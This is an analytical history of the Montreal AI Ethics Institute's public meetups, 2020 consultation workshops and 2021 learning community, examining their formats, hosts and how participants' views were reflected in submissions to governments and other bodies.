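# The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's meetups, workshops and learning community

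## What is the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and what has it offered the public?

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) is a non-profit that publishes on the social effects of artificial intelligence. For some years, it also brought members of the public together to discuss them. Abhishek Gupta, a software engineer, and Renjie Butalid, then associate director of McGill University's centre for entrepreneurship, founded it in 2018. It grew out of a reading and discussion group that Gupta had started in Montreal the year before.

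The institute's main offering to the public was the meetup, a single open session where people discussed readings on a topic in AI ethics. Some meetups were also consultation workshops, where the organisers gathered comments for a written submission to a government or other body. In early 2021 the institute also ran a "learning community", an eight-week online seminar for a selected group, with a livestream for everyone else.

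Nearly all the evidence about these programmes comes from the institute, its founders or people close to them. The fullest early account outside the institute's own publications is Akif's *Exploring the ethical implications of AI* (2019), a profile of Gupta in the university magazine McGill News. Even this is not really an outsider's view, because it rests largely on what Gupta said, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The MAIEI Learning Community Report* (2021) lists Mo Akif as a former director of communications at the institute.

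### Why Gupta started the meetups

Gupta earned a computer science degree from McGill in 2015 and later worked at Microsoft as a machine learning engineer. According to Akif, ethics was at first a passing interest for him. Gupta was building a startup that used deep learning to predict the outcomes of mental health treatment when he was invited to the United Nations' AI for Good Global Summit in 2017. The discussions there persuaded him that one startup could do little about the larger problem.

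Gupta chose a discussion group because he had begun to worry that the important debates about AI were happening behind closed doors, while public events tended to be lectures that gave the audience no part in those debates. At a meetup, people did the reading beforehand and spent the session talking. The description of Montreal's AI events is Gupta's impression, as Akif reports it, and nobody seems to have checked it against a count of the events.

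Butalid remembers the beginning a little differently. In the institute's *Open Letter* (2024), Butalid says the two first met in early 2017, when Gupta wanted advice on funding an AI ethics community in Montreal. Butalid advised building an organisation around the community and trusting that the resources would follow. The summit took place that June, so if Butalid's date is right, Gupta had the community in mind some months earlier, and the summit probably confirmed an existing plan. Butalid registered the institute's web domain in May 2018, and *In Memoriam* (2024), the institute's obituary of Gupta, gives the same month for the launch. Gupta became the institute's public face, while Butalid looked after operations, fundraising and partnerships.

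The meetups were only part of the institute's work. Gupta told Akif that he founded it because there was plenty of talk about AI ethics and very little action, which is a different complaint from the one about lectures. He wanted practical tools, such as a framework for evaluating mental health applications that he developed with Carl Mörch, a psychologist at the Université du Québec à Montréal. Even in an announcement of a discussion meetup on McGill University's *GSFS Advising*, dated 29 November with no year, the institute's mission statement mentions technical and policy research but not public education.

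### From "public competence" to "AI ethics literacy"

When the institute described its work with the public, it used the term "public competence" early on. Its entry in the Montreal Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* gives its mission as building "public competence and understanding of the societal impacts of AI" and equipping people to help shape technical and policy measures. Competence here includes being able to influence how others use AI, as well as knowing something about it. In 2019, Gupta gave the example of automated political propaganda. He told Akif that the best defence was more competent citizens who would ask how credible a source was and know what to look for.

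By September 2021, the learning community report used a new phrase, "democratizing AI literacy". The phrase had gained the word "ethics" by the time of *Abhishek vs Terminator*, an episode of the podcast Important, Not Important that the institute's *Press* page dates to March 2022. The site's motto is still "Democratizing AI ethics literacy". The institute's *About* page, whose text seems to date from mid-2025, combines the old and new vocabularies, with the institute spreading literacy and "civic competence" as the foundation of change. An institute press release from November 2025 uses the shorter "AI literacy for all".

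Literacy is easier to supply than competence in the early sense. A newsletter can improve a reader's understanding of AI, but competence takes practice at arguing and a way for those arguments to reach a decision. Still, a change in slogan is poor evidence of a change in purpose, and the institute still promises on its About page to help people shape the future of AI. Its activities in each period are better evidence.

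### The programmes from 2017 to 2024

According to the obituary, Gupta hosted meetups in Montreal throughout 2017. An early speaker biography from FWD50, a Canadian conference on digital government, describes him as lead organiser of the "AI Ethics" group on the events website Meetup.com. Meetup's *AI Ethics* listing shows him hosting a session on algorithmic discrimination in the workplace, which was supposed to end in a short article summarising the participants' views. Akif writes that by March 2019 the meetups were free and ran twice a month, on subjects from the future of work to the inclusivity of smart cities.

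Some early consultation workshops dealt with the Montreal Declaration for the Responsible Development of AI, a set of ethical principles for people who develop and use AI, drawn up in a project led from the Université de Montréal. Its organisers put a first draft, with seven principles, online for public comment in November 2017 and completed the text in December 2018. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the university and the project's scientific co-director, told Akif that Gupta quickly organised seven meetings to go through the seven principles. A surviving listing for the meeting on responsibility gives the Montreal Neurological Institute as the venue. Gupta later signed the finished Declaration on behalf of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which is one of 306 organisations listed as signatories.

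Dilhac ran the Declaration and had no post at the institute, so Dilhac's remarks provide some outside confirmation that the 2017 meetings took place. However, Dilhac was a supporter, and the remarks appeared in a friendly profile.

After it was founded, the institute added other work alongside the meetups. In December 2018 it called for applications to a fellowship, and in March 2019 Gupta expected ten researchers to start a twelve-month programme that summer. The institute also wrote to public bodies. In March 2020, for example, its staff responded to a consultation by Canada's Privacy Commissioner on AI and privacy law.

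The pandemic then ended in-person meetings. According to the obituary, Gupta moved the meetups online in 2020, which opened them to people outside Montreal. The institute also published more in those months. The first *State of AI Ethics Report*, a long compilation of research and commentary, came out in June 2020, and four more volumes followed by July 2021.

The learning community met over Zoom for eight weeks in the winter of 2021, and in September the institute published a report containing chapters by the community's members. The institute was still holding ordinary meetups, since a post on its site from about May 2021 offers ten takeaways from "our meetup".

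Fewer meetings are on record after that. Gupta's own list of talks includes an online discussion of the sixth *State of AI Ethics Report*, which he convened in February 2022, the month the report appeared. The host was another community, EV.DO, of which he was a member, and the listing describes a group that he wanted to bring together there regularly. This is evidence that Gupta was still interested in the format, but not that the institute was running a programme.

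Gupta, by then director for responsible AI at the Boston Consulting Group, died in India on 30 September 2024, aged 31. Butalid had spent the intervening years building a company in digital assets and risk management. In the foreword to the institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025), Butalid describes returning to lead the organization. According to the open letter of December 2024, closing the institute had at first looked like the most straightforward option.

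The letter's plans centred on the newsletter, *The AI Ethics Brief*, which was to come out every two weeks. Butalid also hoped for a memorial scholarship or seminar series at McGill, and for "paid staff, researchers, and funded projects", which suggests the institute had little of any of these. The letter contains no plan to bring back the meetups. Gupta's death alone doesn't explain their disappearance, since the last clear sign of a meetup predates it by more than three years.

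### What happened to the Meetup.com group

The original group is still active on Meetup, which can mislead people looking for the institute. By April 2024 its page carried a notice that the institute no longer used the group and that events from 2020 onwards were not the institute's. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance & Safety Canada, a separate network, was running it. The page now describes a Montreal community that wants to steer AI "towards less risk", in partnership with that network, and notes at the bottom that the group "also used to host events by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute".

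The contact address there belongs to Horizon Omega, a Canadian non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Some of the recent activity is Horizon Omega's own. Its *HΩ 2025 Review* reports that it launched a Montreal series on AI safety, ethics and governance in September 2025 and by the end of the year had held 18 talks or workshops and a hackathon, with 218 registered participants, plus eight coworking sessions.

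This makes the institute's work harder to measure. The group's page shows 72 past events, but that total appears to include meetups run by later organisers as well as Gupta's. It also probably leaves out the institute's online meetups of 2020 and 2021, which took place outside the group if the notice is right. The present membership is no better as a guide, since people who joined for AI safety talks in 2025 had nothing to do with the institute.

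The group's old listings can now mislead. For example, the 2017 session on the Declaration appears under a name the group took later, Montreal AI Governance, Ethics & Safety. According to Meetup, one of the group's 2026 events opened with a survey of Montreal organisations working on AI safety, ethics and governance. The announcement names seven organisations, not including the institute, and ends in an ellipsis. The list is unfinished, so the omission is only weak evidence, but it suggests that the group has moved far from its origins.

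### What still runs in late 2026

The institute's pages are inconsistent about whether the learning community is still running. The About page lists it under "What We Do" and describes it in the present tense as a cohort-based programme. The *Learning Community* page uses the past tense throughout, as in "we livestreamed" and "our goal was". The second page is more believable, because it presents an "inaugural cohort" but no later one, and the members' biographies have not changed since 2021. One biography still describes its subject as an organiser of that year's Mozilla Festival. The 2021 report also mentions a first cohort, so the institute evidently planned more, but there is no sign that it ran another.

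There is also no sign of an institute-run meetup from 2022 onwards. One or two may have gone unnoticed, since small events can leave little trace and the institute had given up the group where it used to advertise them, but a regular series would be harder to miss. The About page does not list meetups among the institute's activities, and the site's *Conferences and events* category contains research summaries and reports on events run by others. *ALL IN Conference 2025* (Baritugo, 2025) is a typical report, in which a member of the institute's staff shares four takeaways from a conference in Montreal.

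The institute still appears at events, usually as a guest. McGill University's *How MTL Does AI Right* (2025) advertised an afternoon event in February 2025 on how three Montreal organisations, including the institute, were advancing ethical AI. A group called the Sincere Data Collective hosted it with partners at McGill. One of the two named speakers was to present the work of Open North, another of the three organisations. The other was listed as an author and education technology entrepreneur, with no stated link to the institute. It is unclear what the institute itself contributed. According to the institute's *Insights & Perspectives* page, its director of partnerships, Connor Wright, gave a keynote in spring 2026 at a Montreal forum on AI in creative agencies. The keynote was a lecture, a format Gupta had wanted to get away from.

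The closest thing to the old meetups came in June 2026. The institute's *The AI Ethics Brief #193* announced a session that the institute had "helped shape" at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency held in Montreal that year. The session, on 25 June, was for members of the public to deliberate about the AI futures they wanted, and three more were to follow in July, one in London and two online. This is participation in something like Gupta's sense, but the series was short, the institute was one contributor, and the first session took place inside a research conference.

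Publishing, by contrast, is regular. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's home page shows issue 202 of the newsletter on 27 October 2026, two weeks after issue 201. The institute also runs columns alongside the newsletter that depend heavily on outside writers, including students and affiliates of a research lab at Purdue University and, in another column, students at McGill. The *State of AI Ethics Report* returned in November 2025 after a gap of nearly four years, and the eighth volume came out in November 2026.

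The institute has moved from holding meetings to publishing, though outsiders can still take part, mostly by writing. The institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026)* (2026), a call for contributors, invited practitioners, researchers, advocates, policymakers and "community members" to submit an expression of interest and said that they could challenge the proposed outline. This asks more of people than a meetup did. In 2019 Akif described a French high school teacher arguing about self-driving cars with doctoral students, and the teacher only had to read something and turn up.

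## How did the meetups, workshops and learning community work?

Around 2018, a typical meetup lasted 90 minutes, and people had to prepare for it. One meetup, held at McGill University, was about algorithmic discrimination in the workplace. In the Meetup listing, Gupta assigned a "beginner" reading on economic models of discrimination and a "veteran" reading called "Data-Driven Discrimination at Work". He also asked people to join the group on Slack, where the discussion would start before the meetup.

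The session began at 6:30 p.m. with a five-minute introduction. People then took five minutes to form groups and talked within them for twenty. From 7:00 the groups took turns presenting, each with three minutes to report its views and four minutes to answer questions from the others. The last five minutes were for wrapping up.

Presentations therefore took up more than half the evening. At seven minutes each, at most seven groups could present in the 55 minutes. Gupta wanted groups of three or four, so the timetable suited 21 to 28 people. A bigger crowd would have needed larger groups, shorter turns or a later finish. Gupta mentions at least one "packed house", so the organisers probably had to improvise sometimes.

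The format took a while to settle. According to its Meetup listing, the group's second session ran from 10:00 to 11:30 a.m. on a Wednesday in July 2017, at the Université de Montréal. The subject was how to embed values in machines, and the readings were only "suggested". The organisers had changed the time and agenda because Yoshua Bengio, the university's best-known AI researcher, was coming. The time probably suited students and academics, but few people with ordinary jobs could have gone.

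The institute also held working sessions, where participants tried to build an ethical framework together over more than one meeting. In the Meetup listing for one session, the organisers allowed 50 minutes for groups to draft their own versions and 30 for everyone to debate the points still in dispute. This timetable was better for settling disagreements than a series of short presentations, but harder on newcomers, who had to catch up on the readings from three earlier sessions before they came.

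### Why Gupta ran the sessions this way

Gupta wrote an article about one meetup, hoping it would help other people organise similar events. He explained there that he broke the audience into small groups because he believed large ones stop some people from speaking. He thought everyone in a group of three or four would feel responsible for contributing.

The arithmetic supports his view. Four people sharing twenty minutes can have five minutes each, while 28 people in a single conversation would have about 43 seconds each. But in small groups, each person hears only two or three others at any length. They hear from the other groups only through three-minute summaries, and a hurried presenter can easily leave out the one member who disagreed. A group with no technical member could also spend all twenty minutes discussing a mistaken idea of how a system worked, with only the four minutes of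 questions to correct it.

Gupta made the readings mandatory so that people would build competence by working through the material and the group would not have to spend the evening on the basics. But he reports that "quite a few people manage to complete them", which means that others did not, and nothing suggests that he turned anyone away.

The amount of reading varied. For an evening on algorithms in politics, held at Expedia's offices, the Meetup listing had two mandatory readings, including a study of automated accounts in the 2016 US election. Other evenings had five or six, mostly short news and opinion pieces. Gupta sensibly kept the minimum down by putting longer material in a separate list of "adventurous" readings. Even so, people were at a disadvantage if they had no free time in the days before a meetup or did not read English comfortably. All the readings on these lists were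 in English, although Montreal is a mostly French-speaking city.

The guiding questions were meant to keep discussion of a very broad subject focused, but they also contained assumptions. At a meetup on retail, Gupta asked for three ways customers could push for more ethical uses of AI in shaping consumer behaviour. Participants who thought shops should not use AI to shape behaviour at all would have had to reject the question first.

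### The smart-cities meetup

The best-documented evening was on inclusivity in smart cities, which use sensors, data and automated systems to run their services. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute organised it with the Global Shapers Montreal Hub, the local branch of a World Economic Forum network for young people.

The meetup took place between 7 May 2018, when one of the readings came out, and 27 August 2018, when Gupta's article about the evening appeared on the blogging site Medium, according to his list of publications. In the article, he calls the meetup the most recent one. The copy on the institute's website, dated 16 August 2019, is a repost.

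The evening opened with half an hour of registration and networking and then followed the usual timetable. Gupta put two questions to the groups:

1. What three concrete steps can citizens take to engage city officials on the issues in the readings?
2. What are three ways to improve "public competence" in discussing ethics, inclusion and privacy when cities use AI?

The five mandatory readings included New York City's announcement of a task force on the automated systems its agencies used, an Atlantic article titled "Stop Saying 'Smart Cities'", and NewCities' *AI in Smart Cities* (2018), which Gupta wrote himself. He describes useful systems that have hidden drawbacks. Sensors that detect potholes, for example, let a city act early, but they can also take away residents' say over which problems matter most, and a city that installs them only in some districts will get a biased picture. Software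 that sends drivers down lesser-known roads may cut congestion by moving traffic into quiet neighbourhoods. Gupta concludes that technical experts, planners, officials and residents from every part of a city need to address these problems together.

Some of the groups' proposals were about education, such as seminars in public libraries, AI ethics in the high school curriculum and training for officials. One group wanted the city to set out clearly how residents could take part in decisions about AI systems, with young people on the task forces and some means of holding the consultations to account. It suggested that the city could start by choosing residents the way courts choose juries. Another group asked for transparency requirements whenever a city deploys AI.

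The jury proposal is the most interesting of these because it addresses a weakness of the meetup, which was that everyone there that evening had chosen to come. Jury selection starts from a random draw, so it reaches people who would never volunteer.

One group argued that policymakers needed more room to make mistakes with new technology, because fear of failing in public led them to make conservative choices. That argument is in tension with the calls for accountability and transparency. A debate between the groups could have been valuable, but Gupta does not record one. He agrees that officials need room to experiment and adds that regulation would have to be agile too.

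Some participants contributed experience that the readings could not have provided. One had worked with the city's smart-city department, where the team wrote future scenarios as novels set in 2025 and used the controversial cases in them to start discussions with officials. A group also asked what cities without Montreal's supply of AI experts should do, and according to Gupta the question held the whole room's attention.

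It is harder to judge how far the proposals were the participants' own. The first question assumed that citizens should engage with officials, and Gupta's essay had already recommended involving residents, so the call for a participation process partly repeated those ideas. Gupta also chose what to include in the article, mixes his own opinions with the groups', and does not say how many people supported any idea. The article is therefore good evidence of the range of things people said, but not of what the participants as a whole believed.

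### What hosts and partners supplied

The meetups had no fixed venue, and hosts usually provided the room. According to Gupta, the engineering firm Arup and the Global Shapers hosted the smart-cities evening and paid for the food and drink. The consultancy Deloitte hosted a session on how automation affects work, and Espace CDPQ, a business hub in Montreal, hosted one on the Montreal Declaration.

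The subject of a meetup was often close to the host's business. Arup advises cities, and Deloitte advises companies on automation. The retail meetup took place at Lightspeed, which sells software to shops. Two of its six mandatory readings came from the corporate publishing channels of SAP and IBM, and two of the three adventurous ones came from Microsoft and the consultancy Avanade. All four companies sell technology to retailers. There is no evidence that any host tried to steer a discussion, and people who work in an industry can contribute useful knowledge. But the offices of companies with a financial stake in the questions discussed were an awkward meeting place for someone who objected to debates behind closed doors.

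The institute also organised meetups with university partners. McGill University's *Discussion with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute* (2019) announced a joint meetup on 29 November 2019 with a series of talks and workshops on feminist and accessible technology. The series had its own funders, including Canada's research council for the social sciences, the AI company Element AI and a feminist bookstore. It presumably had its own audience too, which would have helped the institute reach people who did not follow AI events. The organisers promised to circulate the readings a week ahead.

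The institute also took the format to other organisations. For a session announced on the University of Toronto's *State of AI Ethics* page, the organisers planned to send out material from the institute's research internship programme beforehand. One guiding question was which voices were missing from AI ethics and how to bring them in.

### Online sessions and fees

When the meetups moved to Zoom, the institute began to describe them as a "flipped classroom". In teaching, the term means that students study the material at home and use class time for discussion. The institute explained its version on the event page for *AI Ethics in the APAC Region*, a session about Asia and the Pacific. People did the readings, split into groups to discuss them, and then came back together to share their findings.

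This was a new name for an old method. The 2019 McGill announcement described the same steps, and the 2018 evenings followed essentially the same ones. However, the online event pages don't mention the timed presentations or the four minutes of questions from other groups. If the organisers dropped the questions, groups no longer had to defend their views to people who had not helped form them.

Zoom let the institute work with partners whose audiences could not come to a meeting room in Montreal. It ran the Asia-Pacific session with Women in AI, an international network, and the University of New South Wales in Australia. Both could bring people who knew the region, and the subjects included the region's responsibility in the AI debate. The institute later reprinted ten takeaways from the meetup in its publication *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021). It ran *Preserving the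 Ecosystem*, a session on AI and the environment, with a group called AI Policy Labs. Participants had two reports on AI and climate change to read.

Akif and the McGill announcement both confirm that the 2019 meetups were free. On the page for the Asia-Pacific session, the institute stated that "all our events are free" and asked for donations, but a ticket for the environment session cost $10. Neither event page has a date, although the Asia-Pacific meetup took place by July 2021 and the web address of one environment reading points to December 2020 or later. The institute may have started or stopped charging between the two sessions, or the environment session may have been an exception. A $10 ticket is a barrier for some people, and the page did not offer a reduced price.

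In December 2021, some months after the Asia-Pacific meetup, the institute held an online workshop that relied less on reading. It ran the workshop with the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, which had screened a set of films during the week before. According to Gupta's list of talks, the workshop centred on the films, and the institute added some suggested readings and viewings. The topics included behaviour nudging and the future of work, both familiar from the Montreal evenings. Watching a film takes less effort than reading six articles, and the screenings may have drawn people more interested in cinema than in AI. A film is probably a weaker basis for discussing the details of a policy, but Gupta's aim was to help participants hold better-informed discussions with their families, colleagues and communities.

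### The learning community

Anyone could come to a meetup, but people had to apply to join the learning community. On the launch page for *The MAIEI Learning Community Report (September 2021)* (2021), the Montreal AI Ethics Institute writes of "a wealth of talented applications" but doesn't say how many it received or how it chose among them.

Staff of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute facilitated the weekly seminars, which covered topics from "emotional systems" to digital labour. The cohort discussed the research, while everyone else watched the livestream and could comment in the Zoom chat. The institute called this an "open learning model", but for the wider public the seminars were closer than the meetups to the lectures Gupta had complained about.

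The institute lists 16 members. They included:

- a machine learning manager at a suicide prevention charity and a software engineer on Twitter's machine learning ethics team;
- a science journalist who wrote for The New Yorker;
- a policy adviser at the European Parliament and an investigator at Ukraine's Business Ombudsman Council;
- a philosopher and the head of an AI outreach programme, both working in Mexico;
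- a research engineer in Nepal;
- a design researcher, a doctoral candidate studying online hate speech in India, and a law graduate who was a director of a company developing psychedelic medicines.

The 16 members varied by country and profession. At least seven already built AI systems, taught or wrote about AI, or worked for an organisation devoted to it. The institute valued the variety of members' backgrounds for what they could tell one another, and gave connectivity problems in Mexico and recent events in Ukraine as examples.

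The cohort's report, dated 21 September 2021, names 15 contributors, all of them from the list of 16. The missing member is Antonios Koulianos, the adviser at the European Parliament. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute presents the report as critical commentary on what people had done about the social problems of AI, what had worked and what remained to be done. It has four chapters:

- "Design and Techno-isolationism" connects the design of technology with isolation.
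- "Facebook and the Digital Divide" is about unequal access to digital technology, with perspectives from Myanmar, Mexico and India.
- "Future of Work" returns to a subject that the meetups had covered at Deloitte.
- "Media & Communications & Ethical Foresight" combines the media with the attempt to anticipate a technology's ethical problems before they arise.

The selection of members mattered most visibly in the Facebook chapter. Two members worked in Mexico and another studied online hate speech in India, so the cohort could draw on direct knowledge of two of the chapter's three countries. None of the 16 biographies mentions Myanmar, the third. An open evening in Montreal might have drawn people with similar knowledge, but only by chance.

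### A cohort compared with an open evening

The eight-week cohort gave members time to change their minds. They could make a claim one week, read more, and return to it the next, whereas meetup participants had twenty minutes in a small group and might never see the other members again. Cohort members also learned how each other's work and country shaped their views. This familiarity may be why the institute could run seminars for 16 people when Gupta thought three or four was the right size for a discussion, since people who hold back among strangers often speak more freely by the third or fourth meeting.

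Writing a chapter is a harder test than giving a three-minute presentation, because an author has to find evidence, deal with objections and agree on a text with co-authors, and readers can check the result. The smart-cities groups could propose a panel of residents chosen like a jury without working out who would run the selection or what powers the panel would have. They had no time to work out these details, and Gupta had not asked them to.

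The open evening was better for people who wanted to find out whether the subject interested them before giving up two months of their time. It also let people meet others whom a selection committee might never have picked. Gupta mentions a Montreal high school student who had become a regular and whose views, as someone who had grown up with AI, he found fascinating. The student would have struggled to compete for a place with a New Yorker writer and a Twitter engineer.

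Regulars like this student also make the contrast less clear, since someone who came every two weeks for a year could have attended far more sessions than the cohort did. But the regulars didn't have a fixed group or a shared piece of work. The early working sessions had offered both to some extent, and anyone willing to catch up on the reading could join.

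## What became of the views that participants expressed?

Gupta's discussion group first had an official channel for its views in November 2017, when the draft Montreal Declaration opened for public comment. Gupta spread discussion of the draft's seven values over several evenings. At the third session, according to its Meetup listing, people chose between groups on knowledge and democracy. On Meetup, Gupta described the session on responsibility as the final one.

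The next session was a read-through of the whole document. In the Meetup listing, Gupta said he planned to merge the comments from the "previous 4 sessions" into a single submission. If the group wanted significant changes, it would also publish a document of its opinions. He set aside 80 minutes for the read-through, or about eleven minutes for each value. That left little time to settle disagreements from the four earlier evenings, so whoever wrote up the comments probably had to settle some of them alone.

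The series had five meetings (four sessions and a read-through), but Dilhac, the Declaration's scientific co-director, remembered seven. He may have been thinking of the seven principles, or Gupta may have held other meetings outside the series.

Dilhac also told Akif that Gupta and his team went on to prepare a "substantive report" on the Declaration and had "no doubt contributed to its success". As co-director, Dilhac was well placed to know what the drafters did with the comments they received, but he doesn't name a principle or sentence that changed because of the report. "Success" could also mean publicity, since in the same remarks he credits Gupta with stirring up interest among Montreal's AI community. The organisers had invited everyone to comment, so a change that matched the group's wishes might have come from somebody else.

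Gupta told Akif that he had also shared "community-generated insights" in person with Canadian officials and researchers at a G7 conference on AI in December 2018. He didn't specify which insights, so they can't be traced further.

### The consultation workshops of 2020

In 2020 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute held at least eleven workshops that contributed to seven submissions, according to the submissions and the institute's *Public Consultations* page.

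| Recipient | Subject | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Changes to privacy law because of AI | 24 and 27 February |
| Scottish Government | National AI strategy | 4 May |
| Partnership on AI | Norms for publishing AI research | 13 and 20 May |
| European Commission | White paper on AI policy | 27 May and 3 June |
| Santa Clara Principles | Transparency in online content moderation | 17 and 25 June |
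| World Intellectual Property Organization | Intellectual property and AI | 5 July |
| US National Security Commission on AI | Responsible use of AI by government agencies | 23 September |

Eight of these workshops, on five subjects, took place in the nine weeks from 4 May to 5 July. At that pace, a small organisation had little time to write careful minutes. The institute also appears to have answered some consultations without holding a workshop. On the same page, for example, it lists a critique of a contact-tracing app proposed by Mila, the Montreal AI research institute, but mentions no public session.

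### The privacy workshops

The Privacy Commissioner's office invited the institute to comment at a closed roundtable and in writing. The institute finished its written submission on 2 March, four days after the second workshop. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (Snyder Caron and Gupta, 2020) has the staff's recommendations in the main text and the workshop comments in a separate Schedule 1. Mirka Snyder Caron, a senior associate at the institute, edited the schedule, which lists "Montrealers" as its authors.

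The participants discussed eight topics based on the Commissioner's questions and made some specific proposals. One was for a government agency to evaluate new AI systems in areas of public interest, along the lines of Canada's Pest Management Regulatory Agency. Another was for the Privacy Commissioner to score companies with something like the points on a driver's licence. Companies that broke the rules might have to do community service or lose the right to work on certain projects.

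A third proposal, borrowed from hospitals, was for each company to have a resident ethics expert, like a medical ethicist, to oversee the testing of its AI systems. The participants insisted that this person should be able to code in order to know what to ask the programmers.

Because the schedule was separate, the Commissioner could see where the participants and the staff differed. The staff wanted the general privacy law to stay "technologically neutral", meaning it would apply to every technology alike, with rules for particular technologies set out in regulations. The participants agreed that AI was hard to define but thought a purely neutral law would be risky, because AI could reinforce bias on a large scale. On audits, the participants trusted an independent third party to treat everybody equally. The staff also saw a use for auditors but warned that companies might game the audits,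 as they had in finance.

The participants didn't entirely agree among themselves either. When discussing data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect only the data it needs, they concluded that it was insufficient for AI and sometimes impractical. When discussing consent, they cited the same principle as the reason to recommend compulsory opt-outs for data that a company did not need. Snyder Caron kept both positions. One criticises the principle that the other relies on, but they are compatible, since an insufficient rule can still be useful.

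The schedule still has serious gaps as a record of opinion. It gives a total of 73 registrants for the two workshops, but not how many people attended, and anyone who registered for both may have been counted twice. It doesn't include votes or the names of dissenters. Snyder Caron often introduces an idea with "it was proposed", so a reader can't tell how many people supported it.

It is also unclear how independent the two parts of the submission are. Both include the idea that a company should have to prove it complied with the law, rather than the complainant having to prove it didn't. The participants may have persuaded the staff, or the staff may have brought the idea to the workshop.

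### What the institute later attributed to the privacy workshops

Readers can use Schedule 1 to check what the institute later wrote about these participants. In its response on Scotland's AI strategy, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) advised the Scottish Government to align its policies with those of major trading partners. It said that its research and its consultation with the privacy workshops' participants had made it "evident" that companies would adopt rules more readily if the rules varied less and there were less friction between them.

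The schedule offers little evidence that the Montreal participants shared the institute's concern about burdens on business. Some suggested a comparison with the European Union's guidelines, and some worried about overlaps between regulators. But most of their requests, including project licences, compulsory testing and regular ethics training, would have added to companies' obligations. The institute may have been relying mainly on its own research in this passage, but a Scottish official reading it would have assumed that the participants shared the concern.

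The "right to negotiate" moved from a discussion with participants to a recommendation that doesn't mention them. Schedule 1 lists it among the concepts that participants discussed, as a right to negotiate an automated decision with a human being. By June, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) was recommending such a right as its own proposal in its response to the European Commission. Under this version, a person would learn the reasons for a decision and could then dispute them or supply new data. The institute cited Snyder Caron and Gupta's submission as the source and did not credit the workshops. It may have been right not to, since the staff could have thought of the idea first and put it to the participants.

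### How the later submissions used participants' comments

After February the institute stopped giving participants a section of their own, at least in the submissions on Scotland, research publication, the European white paper, content moderation and US national security. On the first page of each, the institute states that workshop contributions "supplemented" the staff's analysis. The amount of credit given to participants in the rest of each submission varies a good deal.

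The Scottish submission attributes three points to the workshop of 4 May. Several participants wanted more concrete guidance on how to put the strategy's vision into practice. Participants also discussed whether AI systems should have to identify themselves as artificial, and the need to translate documentation about AI for people whose first language is not English. These points take up a few sentences in a document with 93 footnotes, which suggests that most of the submission came from the staff's reading.

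Participants most clearly influenced the European submission. The Commission had asked whether facial recognition and similar systems in public places needed further rules. The institute reported that participants had discussed the related issue of contact-tracing apps and had little faith that governments and technology companies would delete the data after the pandemic. One participant suggested asking instead for a good reason *not* to regulate facial recognition, so that opponents of regulation would have to make the case. The institute said that it agreed and "hence" believed that such systems should stay out of public spaces until the EU had rules for them.

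Here a reader can trace one workshop participant's argument to a box that the institute ticked on an official form. Elsewhere in the same submission, the institute called for a ban on facial recognition, which goes further than waiting for rules. It did not say whether the participants wanted a ban.

Participants are less visible in the submission on the Santa Clara Principles, a set of guidelines for how online platforms should account for the posts and accounts they remove. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had asked for comments on expanding the Principles. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) mentioned only one participant, from Bangalore, who had used the Principles to argue for changes to a law on content moderation. The meetups were good at finding this kind of first-hand experience, and it directly answered a question about how people had used the Principles.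 The institute presented everything else as its own view.

That submission shows signs of haste. For instance, the summary recommends revising the Principles every two years, while the full answer recommends every five. The institute also asked the Principles' authors to be open about feedback from organisations that had tried the Principles, but it was less open about the feedback from its own participants.

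The report for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, attributes nothing to participants after the first page, which is a pity because the subject was controversial. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) made six recommendations for limiting the harm from published AI research and discussed seven possible drawbacks. For example, stricter rules might push risky research into a "black market" or give people with a financial interest an excuse to suppress findings. The institute answered some of these objections and accepted others. The objections read like points from a real argument, and some may well have come from the workshops, but the report does not identify their source.

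By its last workshop of 2020, the institute was giving participants more credit for their views. Its *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), which it sent to the US National Security Commission on AI sixteen weeks after the workshop, attributes several points to them. They repeatedly asked how the government had chosen the agencies that would apply the commission's recommendations first. They also wanted guidance for particular departments and worried that the public would not see the documentation on government AI systems.

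One passage there shows how staff can obscure other people's views by restating them. The institute asked the commission to dispel "unwarranted misrepresentations" of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and its threats, which it considered distant and perhaps unlikely. It said it included the point because participants were concerned that the commission had not mentioned how agencies would address "those". If "those" meant the misrepresentations, the participants agreed with the staff. If it meant the threats, the participants wanted the government to take superintelligence seriously, and the institute passed on nearly the opposite message. A separate schedule might have shown which was meant.

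The institute had a practical reason to write in a single voice. The European Commission's form had tick boxes and limited additional comments to 500 characters, and officials reading many responses presumably prefer a clear position to a transcript. But the institute got round the character limits by attaching a long PDF, and it could have attached the workshop comments too. The submissions on Scotland, research publication, the European white paper and content moderation don't even give the number of people who took part.

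### Did the recipients act on any of it?

Submitting a document shows that the institute took part, but not whether the recipient acknowledged the submission or adopted any of its proposals. On its consultations page, the institute describes what it sent and does not claim that any recipient changed a text as a result. The page omits the submission to the US commission and the report on the Montreal Declaration, so it is not a complete record.

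In two cases the institute's relationship with the recipient went beyond sending a document. The Privacy Commissioner's invitation to a closed roundtable suggests that the office valued the institute's expertise, but the invitation probably came before the workshops, so it is not evidence that anyone valued what the participants said. Partnership on AI co-hosted its two workshops, and its staff could have heard the participants directly. This is perhaps the most likely way for a participant to have influenced a recipient in 2020, but points remembered from a discussion leave no citations.

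It would be hard to show that recipients adopted the institute's recommendations, even by comparing their final documents with the submissions. Many of the recommendations, such as greater transparency and more diverse reviewers, were common in AI ethics at the time. Others were already in use. For example, the institute urged conferences to copy NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that had begun to require authors to describe the broader impact of their work. If other conferences later added this requirement, they were more likely to be following NeurIPS than the institute.

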